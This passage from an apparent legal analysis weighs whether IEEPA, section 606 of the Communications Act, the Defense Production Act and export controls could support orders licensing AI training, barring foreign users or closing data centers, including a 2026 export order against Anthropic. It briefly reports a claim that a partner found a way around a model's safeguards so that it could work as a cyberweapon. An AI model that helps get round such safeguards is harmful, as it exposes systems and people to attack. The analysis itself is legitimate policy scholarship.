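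A small foreign shareholding, such as a Singaporean fund's 1 percent stake in an American developer, would be a weak basis for requiring a license for everything the developer trains. Shareholders do not own a company's computers, and under Treasury practice, sanctions on an investor generally extend to a company's property only if sanctioned persons own at least half of the company.

### The TikTok and WeChat cases

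IEEPA has always exempted personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value". In 1988, after officials had seized foreign magazines and books, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which added an exemption for informational materials. Congress expanded that exemption in 1994 to apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The president may not regulate exempt material "directly or indirectly", and the 2020 court cases were largely about the word "indirectly".

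Under Trump's order against TikTok, the Commerce Department prohibited American app stores from offering the app and American companies from hosting it. Officially, these rules applied only to dealings between businesses. TikTok sued in Washington, and three people who made money from TikTok videos sued in Philadelphia. Two judges blocked the rules, but they interpreted the word "indirectly" differently.

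In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the government was trying to control information by cutting off the companies that carried it. The Commerce Department wrote in its memorandum that it aimed to stop users' data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans, and it defined the data to include "text, images, video, and audio". Nichols suggested that the government might be able to close the *New York Times* if it smuggled drugs along with its newspapers, but could not use IEEPA to close it to stop the news.

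In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania evaluated the ban by its effect rather than its purpose. It would prevent more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with about 600 million people abroad, an effect she considered too large to be incidental.

The two tests could lead to different results for Order B. Under Beetlestone's approach, the order would be hard to defend if a model's answers are informational materials, because it would stop them from reaching any foreign user. Under Nichols's approach, much depends on the president's stated aim. An order meant to stop foreigners from using AI agents to break into computers is aimed at conduct, so it is easier to defend than one meant to stop them from learning how to make a virus, which is aimed at information.

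Nichols also read the exemption for personal communications generously. The government argued that users' messages transfer something of value because TikTok profits from them. He answered that telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress had plainly protected, and that the value has to pass between the people communicating. This reading would help a foreign AI user less than it helped TikTok's users, because someone who pays a developer for answers is paying the other party to the exchange. It is also doubtful that a conversation with a model is "personal", since the House committee had in mind private communications between Americans and foreigners.

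Beetlestone's remark about the hypothetical danger from TikTok referred to phrases such as "could potentially be leveraged", and a forecast of an AI catastrophe would use many similar phrases. But she had already found that the ban probably violated the exemption, and she did not rule that a hypothetical danger cannot be a threat under IEEPA. She also did not decide whether the ban needed a new emergency declaration, as the video makers had argued.

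The case over WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, took a different course from TikTok's (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2020). In September 2020, Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat restrictions because they raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, and the government had not shown that it needed a complete ban. A president who got around IEEPA's exemptions could therefore still lose on constitutional grounds, especially if Order B cut off foreign students or researchers living in the United States.

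None of these cases produced a final answer. The Biden administration withdrew Trump's order in 2021 and the parties dropped the TikTok litigation, as the Center for American Progress notes.

### Whether model weights are informational materials

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The weights and the model's software make up the working model, and a developer can send the weights abroad as a file. LawAI considers it unclear whether IEEPA's exemptions cover such a transfer.

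The statute's list of informational materials is open-ended and includes publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. A CD-ROM is useless without a computer, so needing a machine to use the material cannot rule it out. The opposing argument is that people ultimately read, watch or listen to the listed items, whereas nobody reads model weights. In its 1994 conference report, Congress said that no embargo may restrict information protected by the First Amendment, which leaves open whether the First Amendment protects weights. Courts have sometimes treated human-written computer code as protected speech. LawAI thinks the case for weights is weaker, because they serve as instructions to a computer and mean nothing to a human reader.

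An appeals court drew another distinction in 2011, in the case of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer convicted over business with Iran that included software. The court allowed the government to regulate materials made to one buyer's specifications, but not mass-produced ones. Beetlestone relied on this distinction in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Applied to AI, it has odd results:

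| What goes abroad | Argument that it is exempt | Argument that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | Everyone gets the same file, as with a CD-ROM | The file operates a machine and nobody can read it |
| Secret weights sold to one company | Format does not matter | The public never receives them |
| A model's answer to a question | It is text or an image | The model makes it for one customer |
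| A subscription to the model | Without it, the answers cannot reach the user | It is a commercial service |

A model's answer resembles a publication much more than the weights do, but it would get less protection under the rule about made-to-order materials. A court might reasonably decide that the rule does not suit a service that produces millions of different answers a day. Nichols rejected the Treasury regulation behind the rule as a guide to the statute, so a court in Washington might not apply the rule at all.

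The argument for exempting model weights as informational materials is strongest when the developer has already published them and weakest when they are secret and sold under contract. Most frontier models fall in between, because users receive answers but never see the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the company Legion Legaltech argued in a lawsuit filed on June 23, 2026, that the order against Anthropic restricted informational materials.

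Under an exception to this exemption, the president may still restrict informational exports that are "otherwise controlled" under certain provisions of the Export Administration Act of 1979. This would help Order B if weights were on the export control list. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added some weights to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Congress also repealed most of the 1979 act in 2018, so a challenger could argue that the exception now refers to controls that no longer exist. The government would say that the exception also covers the controls that replaced them.

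### Identity checks on cloud customers

The closest the government has come to applying IEEPA to AI training is a proposal about who rents the computers. Developers often train models on chips owned by a cloud company, and a foreign developer that cannot legally import advanced American chips may be able to rent them over the internet.

The Commerce Department proposed its rule in January 2024. It relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. As LawAI describes it, the rule had two main parts:

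- American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records on them, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same.
- They would have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of an advanced AI model usable for cyberattacks.

If a company in Dubai rented 10,000 chips in a Virginia data center to train such a model, the cloud company would have to identify the customer and report the training run. It would not have to report the same run by an American company. But it would have to ask all its customers enough to tell which were foreign, so some of the burden would fall on Americans.

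The proposal fits IEEPA's conditions much better than a training license does. The threat was foreign hackers, the regulated transaction had a foreign party, and knowing who rents the chips directly helps to find the hackers. IEEPA also lets the president require records and reports about the transactions it covers. The rule also would not stop anyone from sending or receiving information. LawAI found that this use of IEEPA had caused much less controversy than President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make American developers report their safety tests.

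The department had not made the rule final when Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. The rescission removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training, but it left in place an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, that called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The identity checks thus kept their legal basis, but a president who wanted the AI reports would need to order them again.

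### Orders A and B, clause by clause

The training license in Order A and the ban on foreign users in Order B do very differently under IEEPA:

| Condition | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual and extraordinary threat | Arguable; stronger if the president names a new danger | The same |
| Foreign source | Probably not, if the fear is an accident or misuse at home | Yes, if the fear is foreign misuse |
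| Deals with the threat | Yes for domestic dangers, but IEEPA does not cover those | Yes for foreign misuse, no for domestic accidents |
| Foreign interest in property | Usually none | Yes, the foreign customer's contract |
| Exemptions | Probably no problem, since training sends nothing abroad | A serious problem |

Order A would struggle to meet the conditions in both the second and third rows. If the president describes the threat as an American company losing control of its model, a training license is a sensible response, but the threat is domestic. If the president describes it as foreign terrorists misusing American models, the threat is foreign, but a license for every large training run in the country seems to address a different threat. The fourth condition would defeat most of the order under either description.

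LawAI suggests a more modest version in which the government could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to take safety measures before selling in the United States. Each sale has a foreign party, and IEEPA expressly allows licenses. A developer that earned 40 percent of its revenue abroad would probably accept the evaluation rather than lose those customers, and its American customers would then get a tested model too. But if the evaluation dealt mainly with dangers to Americans from American users, a challenger would argue that the president was using foreign sales for a purpose other than dealing with the declared emergency, which IEEPA forbids. A developer could also avoid the evaluation by selling only in the United States.

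Order B meets most of the conditions, and a developer that violated it could face a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction. For a $50 million contract with a foreign bank, the fine could be $100 million. Apart from the exemption for informational materials, the order's main weakness is its breadth. A Canadian hospital that used a model to summarize patient records would lose access because of a threat from terrorists. The president could argue that only a complete ban is reliable because terrorists lie about who they are. The 1977 committee probably would not have been persuaded, since it did not want IEEPA to cut Americans off entirely from the people of any other country.

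The agency that wrote the detailed rules for so broad a ban could also be acting arbitrarily if it ignored obvious alternatives. In the TikTok case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Commerce Department had probably done so by banning the app without considering whether a sale to an American owner would remove the danger. Trump had already ordered such a sale, and the department's memorandum mentioned it. For Order B, the obvious alternatives are identity checks and a ban limited to particular countries or users.

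A president who wanted Order B to survive a legal challenge would limit it to models with a named dangerous ability, apply it to what foreign users do with those models rather than what they learn from them, and exempt customers who pass an identity check. Redrafting cannot make Order A lawful, because IEEPA gives the president no power to require a license when an American company trains a model in the United States for American customers and no foreign party is involved, even if the danger is real.

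## Powers over domestic technology under other statutes

Orders A and C regulate American companies inside the United States, so IEEPA provides little authority for them. A president would need another statute, and most of the plausible ones don't require an emergency declaration. The exception is section 606 of the Communications Act, the likely basis for Order C.

### Radio stations and wires

Section 606 contains two powers to close communications facilities. Subsection (c), on radio, dates from 1934, and Congress widened it in 1951. Congress added subsection (d), on wire communication, in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor.

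Under section 606(c), the president may close any "station for radio communication" and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, or let a government department take them over. The president must proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or other national emergency, or a need to preserve American neutrality, and must deem the step necessary for national security or defense. An AI emergency declared under the NEA would probably satisfy the proclamation requirement, provided that a future danger can be an emergency.

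Under section 606(d), the president may close "any facility or station for wire communication", but only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A national emergency of another kind is not enough. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat of war ends. Because subsection (d) does not mention a national emergency, it is one of the statutes for which the Justice Department's 2016 opinion left the NEA's role unsettled.

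Data centers fit subsection (d) much better than subsection (c). The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the transmission of writing, signals and pictures by wire or cable, along with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A data center that answers users' questions receives text over a cable and sends text back. A challenger would reply that composing answers is different from transmitting them, and that a bank does not become a telephone facility because its customers phone it. The argument for closing a data center used only for training is even weaker, because such a center may exchange few messages with outsiders. The president could perhaps close the cables serving the building, but the computers inside could continue training.

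### Whether a server is a "device"

The argument for using section 606(c) on data centers depends on its wording about devices. It goes like this:

1. The statute covers devices that can emit radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles. Computer chips emit small amounts of radiation in that range.
2. The device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". A server running an AI model can give directions to a driver or a drone hundreds of miles away.
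3. The server is therefore a device that the president may close.

LawAI considers this argument possible but doubtful. It suggests that the power could conceivably support a licensing program, presumably because the president could close any data center that trained a model without permission. If so, Order A would also have a basis in section 606(c).

The problem with this argument is that the server's radiation does not help the driver navigate. The radiation fades within a short distance, and the directions reach the driver through a network. The statute is more naturally read to require that the radiation itself help someone navigate, as a radio beacon's signal does. Congress added the wording in 1951 because it feared that enemy aircraft could find their targets by following American radio signals. The looser reading would also let the president shut down any laptop that can run a map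 program, which gives a court a good reason to prefer the narrower one.

If a data center contains a radio link or a wireless router, the president could also try to close that equipment as a "station", but the operator would then switch to a cable and keep the data center running.

LawAI writes that no president has ever used section 606(c). That seems true of the wording about devices, but Franklin Roosevelt relied on section 606 in December 1941 to put radio stations under government control. He acted after an attack and applied the power to actual radio stations, so his example gives little support to Order C.

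Order C therefore fits the trigger in one subsection and the wording about facilities in the other. If a hostile government stole an American model and ran it in a rented data center in Ohio to prepare an attack on the power grid, the president could proclaim a threat of war and make a respectable case for closing the data center under section 606(d). If the fear were instead that an American company would lose control of its own model, there would be no threat of war, and the president would have to rely on the weak argument about devices.

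Compensation could also be disputed. Section 606 requires the government to pay owners "just compensation" when it uses or controls their equipment, but does not clearly require payment for a closure. The owner of a data center worth several billion dollars would certainly seek compensation if the government closed it.

### The Defense Production Act

The powers in the Defense Production Act depend on the needs of the "national defense", not on a declaration under the NEA. The act defines national defense to include homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and some emergency preparedness. Preparing for an emergency means acting before it happens, so a president using this act could largely avoid the dispute over future harm. LawAI cites official guidance that the government can use the act's main powers to protect against cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters.

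The **priorities** power lets the government make a company fill certain contracts before others. Commerce Department rules rate these contracts DX or DO. Companies must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before ordinary orders. Federal agencies used the power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators sooner.

A DX order would be a clumsy way to regulate AI. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and plans a training run that worries the government. The government could place a DX order for the use of 80,000 of them to look for flaws in federal software. The order would delay the training run, but the government would have to pay for the computing, and the developer could call the order a pretext if nobody used the results.

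The **allocations** power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as needed to promote the national defense. LawAI describes how the government could use it to create a partial licensing system by allocating scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety requirements. LawAI considers this unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the act also requires the president to find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. A chip shortage might satisfy this requirement, but if chips were plentiful, fear of what developers will do with them would not.

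The **information** power, in section 705, lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means. President Biden used it in 2023.

### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden imposed the requirement in Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful AI models. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, ten times the level at which Americans are now barred from investing in a Chinese developer. Companies had to report their training plans, who possessed the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests. The department, which had last surveyed the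 AI industry in 1994, was requiring these reports by January 29, 2024, according to LawAI.

Biden used IEEPA only for the part of the order on cloud companies' foreign customers and relied on the Defense Production Act for American developers.

Critics objected that the act is about production, not restriction, and some also argued that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI finds both arguments legally dubious. The first is a weak objection to a reporting duty, because a company that files a report can keep training its model. The second is irrelevant, because the act does not require an emergency.

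A better objection is that section 705 exists to help the government carry out the rest of the act. The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-time surveys of industries that supply the military, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". President George H. W. Bush objected even to the surveys when Congress renewed the act in 1992, saying that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses. President Trump revoked Biden's order before any court ruled on the reporting requirement.

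The objection about production is much stronger against Order A. The original act of 1950 included powers to requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those lapse, and the remaining powers mostly concern getting things made and delivered. One counterexample is from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocations power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. But it did so because American hospitals were short of masks. Order A would restrict training because the product might be dangerous, and the act gives little support for that.

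### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act's main powers, including priorities, allocations and section 705, were due to expire on September 30, 2025. An order under any of them after that date would require Congress to have extended them. It is uncertain whether they are in force in December 2026, and a president would have to settle this before using them. Congress added the outbound investment program to the act in December 2025, which suggests it still had plans for the act, but adding a program does not by itself renew the older powers.

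Section 708 is exempt from the expiry clause. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among companies after finding conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use one to share information about dangers, pause larger training runs, or agree on their pace. The wording plainly covers future danger, but a developer that prefers to keep training can decline to join.

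### Export controls

From 2001 to 2018, US export controls on civilian technology mostly depended on a declared emergency, because Congress had let the underlying statute lapse. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the controls a permanent basis, so the Commerce Department can now require a license under its Export Administration Regulations without the president declaring an emergency.

Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). This rule does not apply to permanent residents. Published software and information are generally exempt from the controls, so the controls do little to restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

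The department can also act without first publishing a rule. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a license for certain exports. The department can do this based on a risk alone, without waiting for a weapon or an attack. In August 2022, it sent such a letter to the chipmaker NVIDIA about sales to China and Russia because it saw a risk that the chips would be put to military use.

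### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The department's June 2026 order against Anthropic was a letter of this kind. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use for hacking. The Miami Herald, citing a person close to the company, reported that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

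On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a license before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

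*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used that power before. The second was a regulation on exports that pose an "unacceptable risk" of ending up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

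The order's terms left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone. Order B would have the same result if it gave developers no time to set up identity checks.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

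The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around the model's safeguards that could make it work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models from being released.

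### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that a foreign customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. This is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers.

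The government's best answer is that someone can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training a rival model on the replies, so giving access amounts to giving away the technology slowly. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to an AI model one.

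Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, so instructions for building a cyberattack tool could qualify. This theory would support blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them from other answers.

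The order's breadth is also a problem, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this breadth unprecedented and criticized the order's secrecy, which left other developers unsure whether they would receive similar orders. In a letter to Lutnick published on June 18, members of Congress also questioned the new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

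Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued in its lawsuit that the order exceeded the 2018 act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The lawsuit also raised the exemption for informational materials. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may never rule on whether access is an export.

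The department seems to have had the weaker argument on that question. A control on the weights would be much easier to defend. Yet the order made two of the most capable models in the world unavailable within hours. The government restricted a technology because of what people might do with it, without the president declaring an emergency.

Because Lutnick acted by letter rather than under a declared emergency, he also did not have to publish a proclamation, justify the order to Congress or risk a forced vote in the Senate. The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it. Concerns about the abuse of emergency powers probably apply to export controls as well.

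Export controls would not directly support Order A, because an American company that trains a model at home with American staff exports nothing. They could still slow the work. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals without permanent residence. If the department put the model's weights under export controls, those 300 would need licenses to work with them, but the other 700 could carry on. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could exclude some of the people best able to fix the model's safety problems.

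### The executive orders of June and September 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, he cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. He did not declare an emergency or name an emergency statute.

The order calls for a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models.

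The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of that promise. It was one as a matter of policy, but the two are legally compatible because section 3(c) limits only what the order itself authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

The center argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. No statute required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. A president who can get this much cooperation from developers has less need to declare an emergency, though a developer willing to go to court could test how much legal authority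 supports the requests.

The order of September 29, 2026, mostly changes terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order would replace the term "artificial intelligence", and Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" in most official documents. The legal definition of AI stays the same for now. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legislation on the new term and suggest any further executive action. Nothing in Dickey's account involves an emergency power.

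### The statutes compared

Two more ordinary powers in LawAI's survey could affect American developers. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company over an unfair practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, and it has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. It could sue over a carelessly released model, but only one case at a time. The president can also attach safety conditions to federal contracts, but a developer could avoid them by not selling to the government.

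Of all these powers, only those in section 606 require a presidential proclamation:

| Statute | Trigger | Reach over domestic activity | Treatment of future danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril or other national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Radio stations and some devices; probably not data centers | "Public peril" arguably covers it |
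| Communications Act, section 606(d) | Proclamation of war or a threat of war | Wire communication facilities, perhaps including data centers that serve users | Covers a threatened war, but not an accident |
| Defense Production Act, priorities and allocations | Needs of the national defense; in force only if Congress has extended them | Contracts and scarce supplies; a poor basis for licensing | Covers preparation for emergencies |
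| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Needs of the act; in force only if Congress has extended it | Reports from developers | Covers information needed for preparation |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Finding of a possible direct threat to national defense | Voluntary agreements only | Conditions that "may pose" a threat are enough |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department rule or letter | Foreign employees and users in the United States; not training by American staff | Risk of misuse is enough |
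| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practice | Companies' treatment of consumers, case by case | "Likely" injury is enough |
| Federal procurement law | Link to economical and efficient purchasing | Companies that sell to the government | No separate test |

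## Whether courts will review the declaration

Using either IEEPA or section 606(c) to regulate AI would probably require a declared emergency, so opponents of an AI order could ask a court to rule that no emergency exists. No court appears to have struck down an NEA declaration for that reason, and judges have usually refused to consider the question. Rulings since 2025 on other laws make it somewhat less certain that judges would refuse again.

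### Rents, oil wells and the militia

The old case that helps challengers most is *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). Congress had capped rents in Washington, D.C., because the First World War had filled the city with government workers. In 1922 it extended the caps and declared that the emergency continued. The owners of an apartment building argued that the emergency had ended. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a court is "not at liberty to shut its eyes to an obvious mistake" when a law is valid only if the facts it declares are true. He thought the emergency was over by 1924, but he sent the case back to the trial court for evidence about 1922.

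If a court can check such a statement by Congress, it can presumably sometimes check one by a president. But a court would struggle to call a ten-year forecast of catastrophe an obvious mistake, because nobody can see today that the catastrophe will not come, whereas people can observe whether there is a housing shortage.

In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared an insurrection in the East Texas oil field and used the National Guard to limit oil production there. A federal court found there had been no uprising, and the Supreme Court upheld its order against the governor in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that courts can decide whether an official has overstepped the limits of military discretion. But he treated the governor's decision to call out troops as conclusive and reviewed only how the governor then used them. The case therefore supports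 review of Orders A, B and C more clearly than review of the declaration behind them.

The president's lawyers would start with *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, refused to serve in the War of 1812. The law let the president call out the militia if the country was invaded or "in imminent danger of invasion", and the Supreme Court held that only the president could decide whether that was so. Justice Joseph Story added that a good way to repel an invasion is to gather troops before the enemy lands. This helps the argument for acting early, although the law in that case mentioned imminent danger and the NEA does not.

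Later courts applied similar reasoning to economic emergencies. In a 1975 ruling on President Nixon's import surcharge, an appeals court for customs cases wrote that courts normally leave the declaration of an emergency alone but "will not hesitate to review the actions taken in response". In 1988, exporters who had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union argued before a federal appeals court in California that President Ford had kept export controls in force without a real emergency. The court declined to consider the argument.

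### The test in *Baker v. Carr*

Courts call an issue that they leave to Congress or the president a political question. The modern test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which voters complained that Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901. The Supreme Court let their case proceed. Justice William Brennan listed six signs of a political question:

1. The Constitution gives the issue to Congress or the president.
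2. Courts have no workable standard for deciding it.
3. A judge would first have to make a policy choice that is not for judges.
4. A ruling would show disrespect for another branch.
5. There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
6. Conflicting answers from different branches would cause embarrassment.

In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the court discussed only the first two. The case concerned a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded in their passports. The subject was diplomatically sensitive, but the court held that judges could decide whether the law was constitutional.

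An AI declaration does not fit the first description well, because the Constitution gives the president no general power to declare emergencies, and the power in the NEA comes from Congress. The government would reply that national security belongs largely to the president, which is more persuasive for Order B than for a license to train models in Texas. The lack of a workable standard is a bigger obstacle to review, because the Act does not define "national emergency".

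Brennan also wrote that courts usually accept a political decision about whether a war has ended, partly because an emergency can demand prompt obedience. But he added that this deference "rests on reason, not habit", and he quoted Holmes's line about obvious mistakes. He gave rent control as an example of a program that mattered but was not central to the emergency effort. Order A looks more like rent control than a call to arms, since the government would need months to set up a licensing office. An order to shut down AI agents that were attacking hospitals would have a much better claim to prompt obedience.

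### The border-wall suits

President Trump's 2019 border wall declaration gave courts about as good an opportunity as they are likely to get to find that there was no emergency. In January he asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the southern border, and Congress provided $1.375 billion. He signed that budget on February 15 and declared an emergency the same day. He planned to take $3.6 billion from military construction, which required an emergency declaration, and $2.5 billion through a counterdrug program, which did not. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, explaining that he wanted to build faster.

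| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | Ruling on the declaration | Ground of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *House of Representatives v. Mnuchin*, District of Columbia, June 2019 | The spending | None | The House had no standing (the right to bring the case); an appeals court revived part of the suit in 2020 |
| *El Paso County v. Trump*, Western Texas, October 2019 | The declaration and the spending | Unlawful, because of the spending | The plan violated that year's appropriations act; an appeals court reversed in December 2020 for lack of standing |
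| *Sierra Club v. Trump* and *California v. Trump*, Northern California, December 2019 | The spending | Left in place | The wall was not military construction that troops needed; an appeals court agreed in 2020 |
| *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump*, District of Columbia, April 2020 | The declaration and the spending | A political question | The judge let some claims against agencies continue |

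In *El Paso County, Texas v. Trump*, Judge David Briones of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas held that the proclamation was unlawful, but he did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that it exceeded the president's authority under the NEA. He relied on a clause in the appropriations act that stopped officials from using other money to increase a program's funding. In December 2019 he blocked the use of military construction money nationwide, as the plaintiffs' lawyers announced in Protect Democracy's *Judge Issues Nationwide Injunction Blocking Trump’s Border Wall* (2019).

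In California, the government argued that the declaration was a political question. Judge Haywood Gilliam based his *Order re MSJ* (2019) on the meaning of the military construction law, so the plaintiffs could win even if there was an emergency.

Only Judge Trevor McFadden in Washington ruled directly on whether a court could decide that no emergency existed. One group of plaintiffs argued that there was no emergency. Another conceded that there might be an emergency but said Trump had used the declaration as a bargaining tactic. At a hearing reported by Bloomberg (2019), the government's lawyer, James Burnham, said of Trump, "If he thinks there's an emergency, he can declare an emergency".

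McFadden dismissed both claims. He called the existence of an emergency at the border "a quintessential political question", and he found nothing in the NEA to guide a judge. As evidence, he listed past declarations over repression in Burma, diamonds from Sierra Leone and Hurricane Katrina. The list shows that presidents have used the word "emergency" loosely, but this doesn't mean the word has no limits, since courts routinely apply the word "reasonable", which people also use loosely.

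McFadden's ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeals court seems to have reviewed its reasoning. President Biden stopped the wall spending in 2021, and McFadden put the case on hold that February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump*.

### The energy emergency and the coal plant

The next ruling could come from a lawsuit that fifteen states filed in Seattle on May 9, 2025, over the energy emergency Trump declared that year. The states claim that the order made agencies disregard the law to speed up energy permits (Shuchart, Petrillo and Opheim, 2025, *State of Washington v. Trump*). According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, agencies had previously used the emergency procedures only for events such as hurricanes and major oil spills.

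In March 2026, the government asked Judge Jamal Whitehead to dismiss the case, arguing that the states had alleged nothing a court could review and that their injuries were "speculative" (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). Seventeen other states offered a brief supporting dismissal. Whitehead does not appear to have ruled. Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* reports that he wondered how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions". An AI emergency declaration could raise the same difficulty if several agencies wrote rules under it.

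A ruling about a Michigan coal plant contains more discussion of the word "emergency". The owner of the J.H. Campbell plant had spent years planning to close it in 2025, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the replacement. Shortly before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay open. It used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which applies outside wartime when the energy secretary determines that "an emergency exists" because of a shortage, a sudden rise in demand "or other causes".

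A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected the order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department rather than the states, and she saw no such need at Campbell.

The ruling helps both sides of the dispute over an AI declaration. The court accepted that a risk can be an emergency before any harm occurs, which would help a president defend the declaration. But it also required urgency and asked whether someone else, in this case the states, could deal with the problem. A challenger would say that in an AI case Congress could, since it can deal with a slow danger by passing a law.

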